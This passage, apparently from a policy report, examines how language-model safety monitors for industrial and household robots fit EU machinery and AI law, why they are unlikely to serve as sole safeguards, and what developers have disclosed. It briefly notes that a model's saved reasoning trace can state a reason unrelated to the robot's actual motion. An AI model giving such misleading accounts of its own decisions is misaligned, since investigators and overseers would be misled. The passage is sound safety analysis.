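Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* that industrial standards require deterministic behaviour, but AI perception is probabilistic. Their language model translates written safety regulations into conditions that a program can check. Two small computers run the checks independently, so the system still works if one fails. They describe their prototype as a path towards category 3 and PL d, not as a certified product. The second computer protects against a broken chip, but if both computers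 run the same vision model, they can both miss the same person.

In Europe, the main law will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

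It is unclear whether that category includes a monitor that stops learning before installation. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that it does, because its behaviour evolved during training. A narrower reading would include only systems that keep changing in use. Until regulators or courts settle this, a developer planning to sell a language-model monitor as a safety component would be wise to expect an outside assessment.

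Whether a monitor has a safety function under EU law also depends on the developer's stated purpose. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program that reads traces would count if it were sold to prevent injuries, but not if it were intended to help engineers find bugs.

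That regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation still imposes general safety requirements, but it has no harmonised standards for AI yet, so developers have no agreed test for a monitor to pass.

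Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never brakes, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Saved reasoning traces could supply part of such a record, but investigators would have to treat them cautiously, because a trace can give a reason that had nothing to do with the robot's motion.

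A language-model monitor is therefore unlikely to qualify as a robot's only protection against injury. It could more realistically be an extra layer on a robot whose certified safeguards already reduce the risk enough without it. The monitor could signal the certified system to slow or stop the robot, but it should not be able to raise a speed limit, cancel a stop or switch off a sensor. With those limits, the robot would be no less safe when the monitor missed a danger than it would be without the monitor, although false stops could still cause harm.

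### What developers have published

Robot developers have published more about the potential benefits of readable reasoning than about its use as a safeguard. NVIDIA lists monitoring among the advantages of Alpamayo-R1's reasoning, and Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 1.5's thinking makes the model's decisions more transparent. Neither statement describes how well a monitor performed on robots in use.

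Google DeepMind has publicly described other safeguards for its 2026 models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop the robot when someone comes close, which Parada calls a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. Those standards also require a level of reliability that the announcement doesn't claim. The model card's ban on safety-critical work covers healthcare and transportation. The company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and it makes users responsible for operating them safely.

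The company or household that installs the robot may therefore have to choose the monitor, its threshold and its fallback. To choose well, they would need to know how many hours the robots ran in ordinary operation, how many alarms the monitor raised, how many of those were real, and which dangers it missed. Simulated benchmarks can't provide this information because their designers decide how often something goes wrong.
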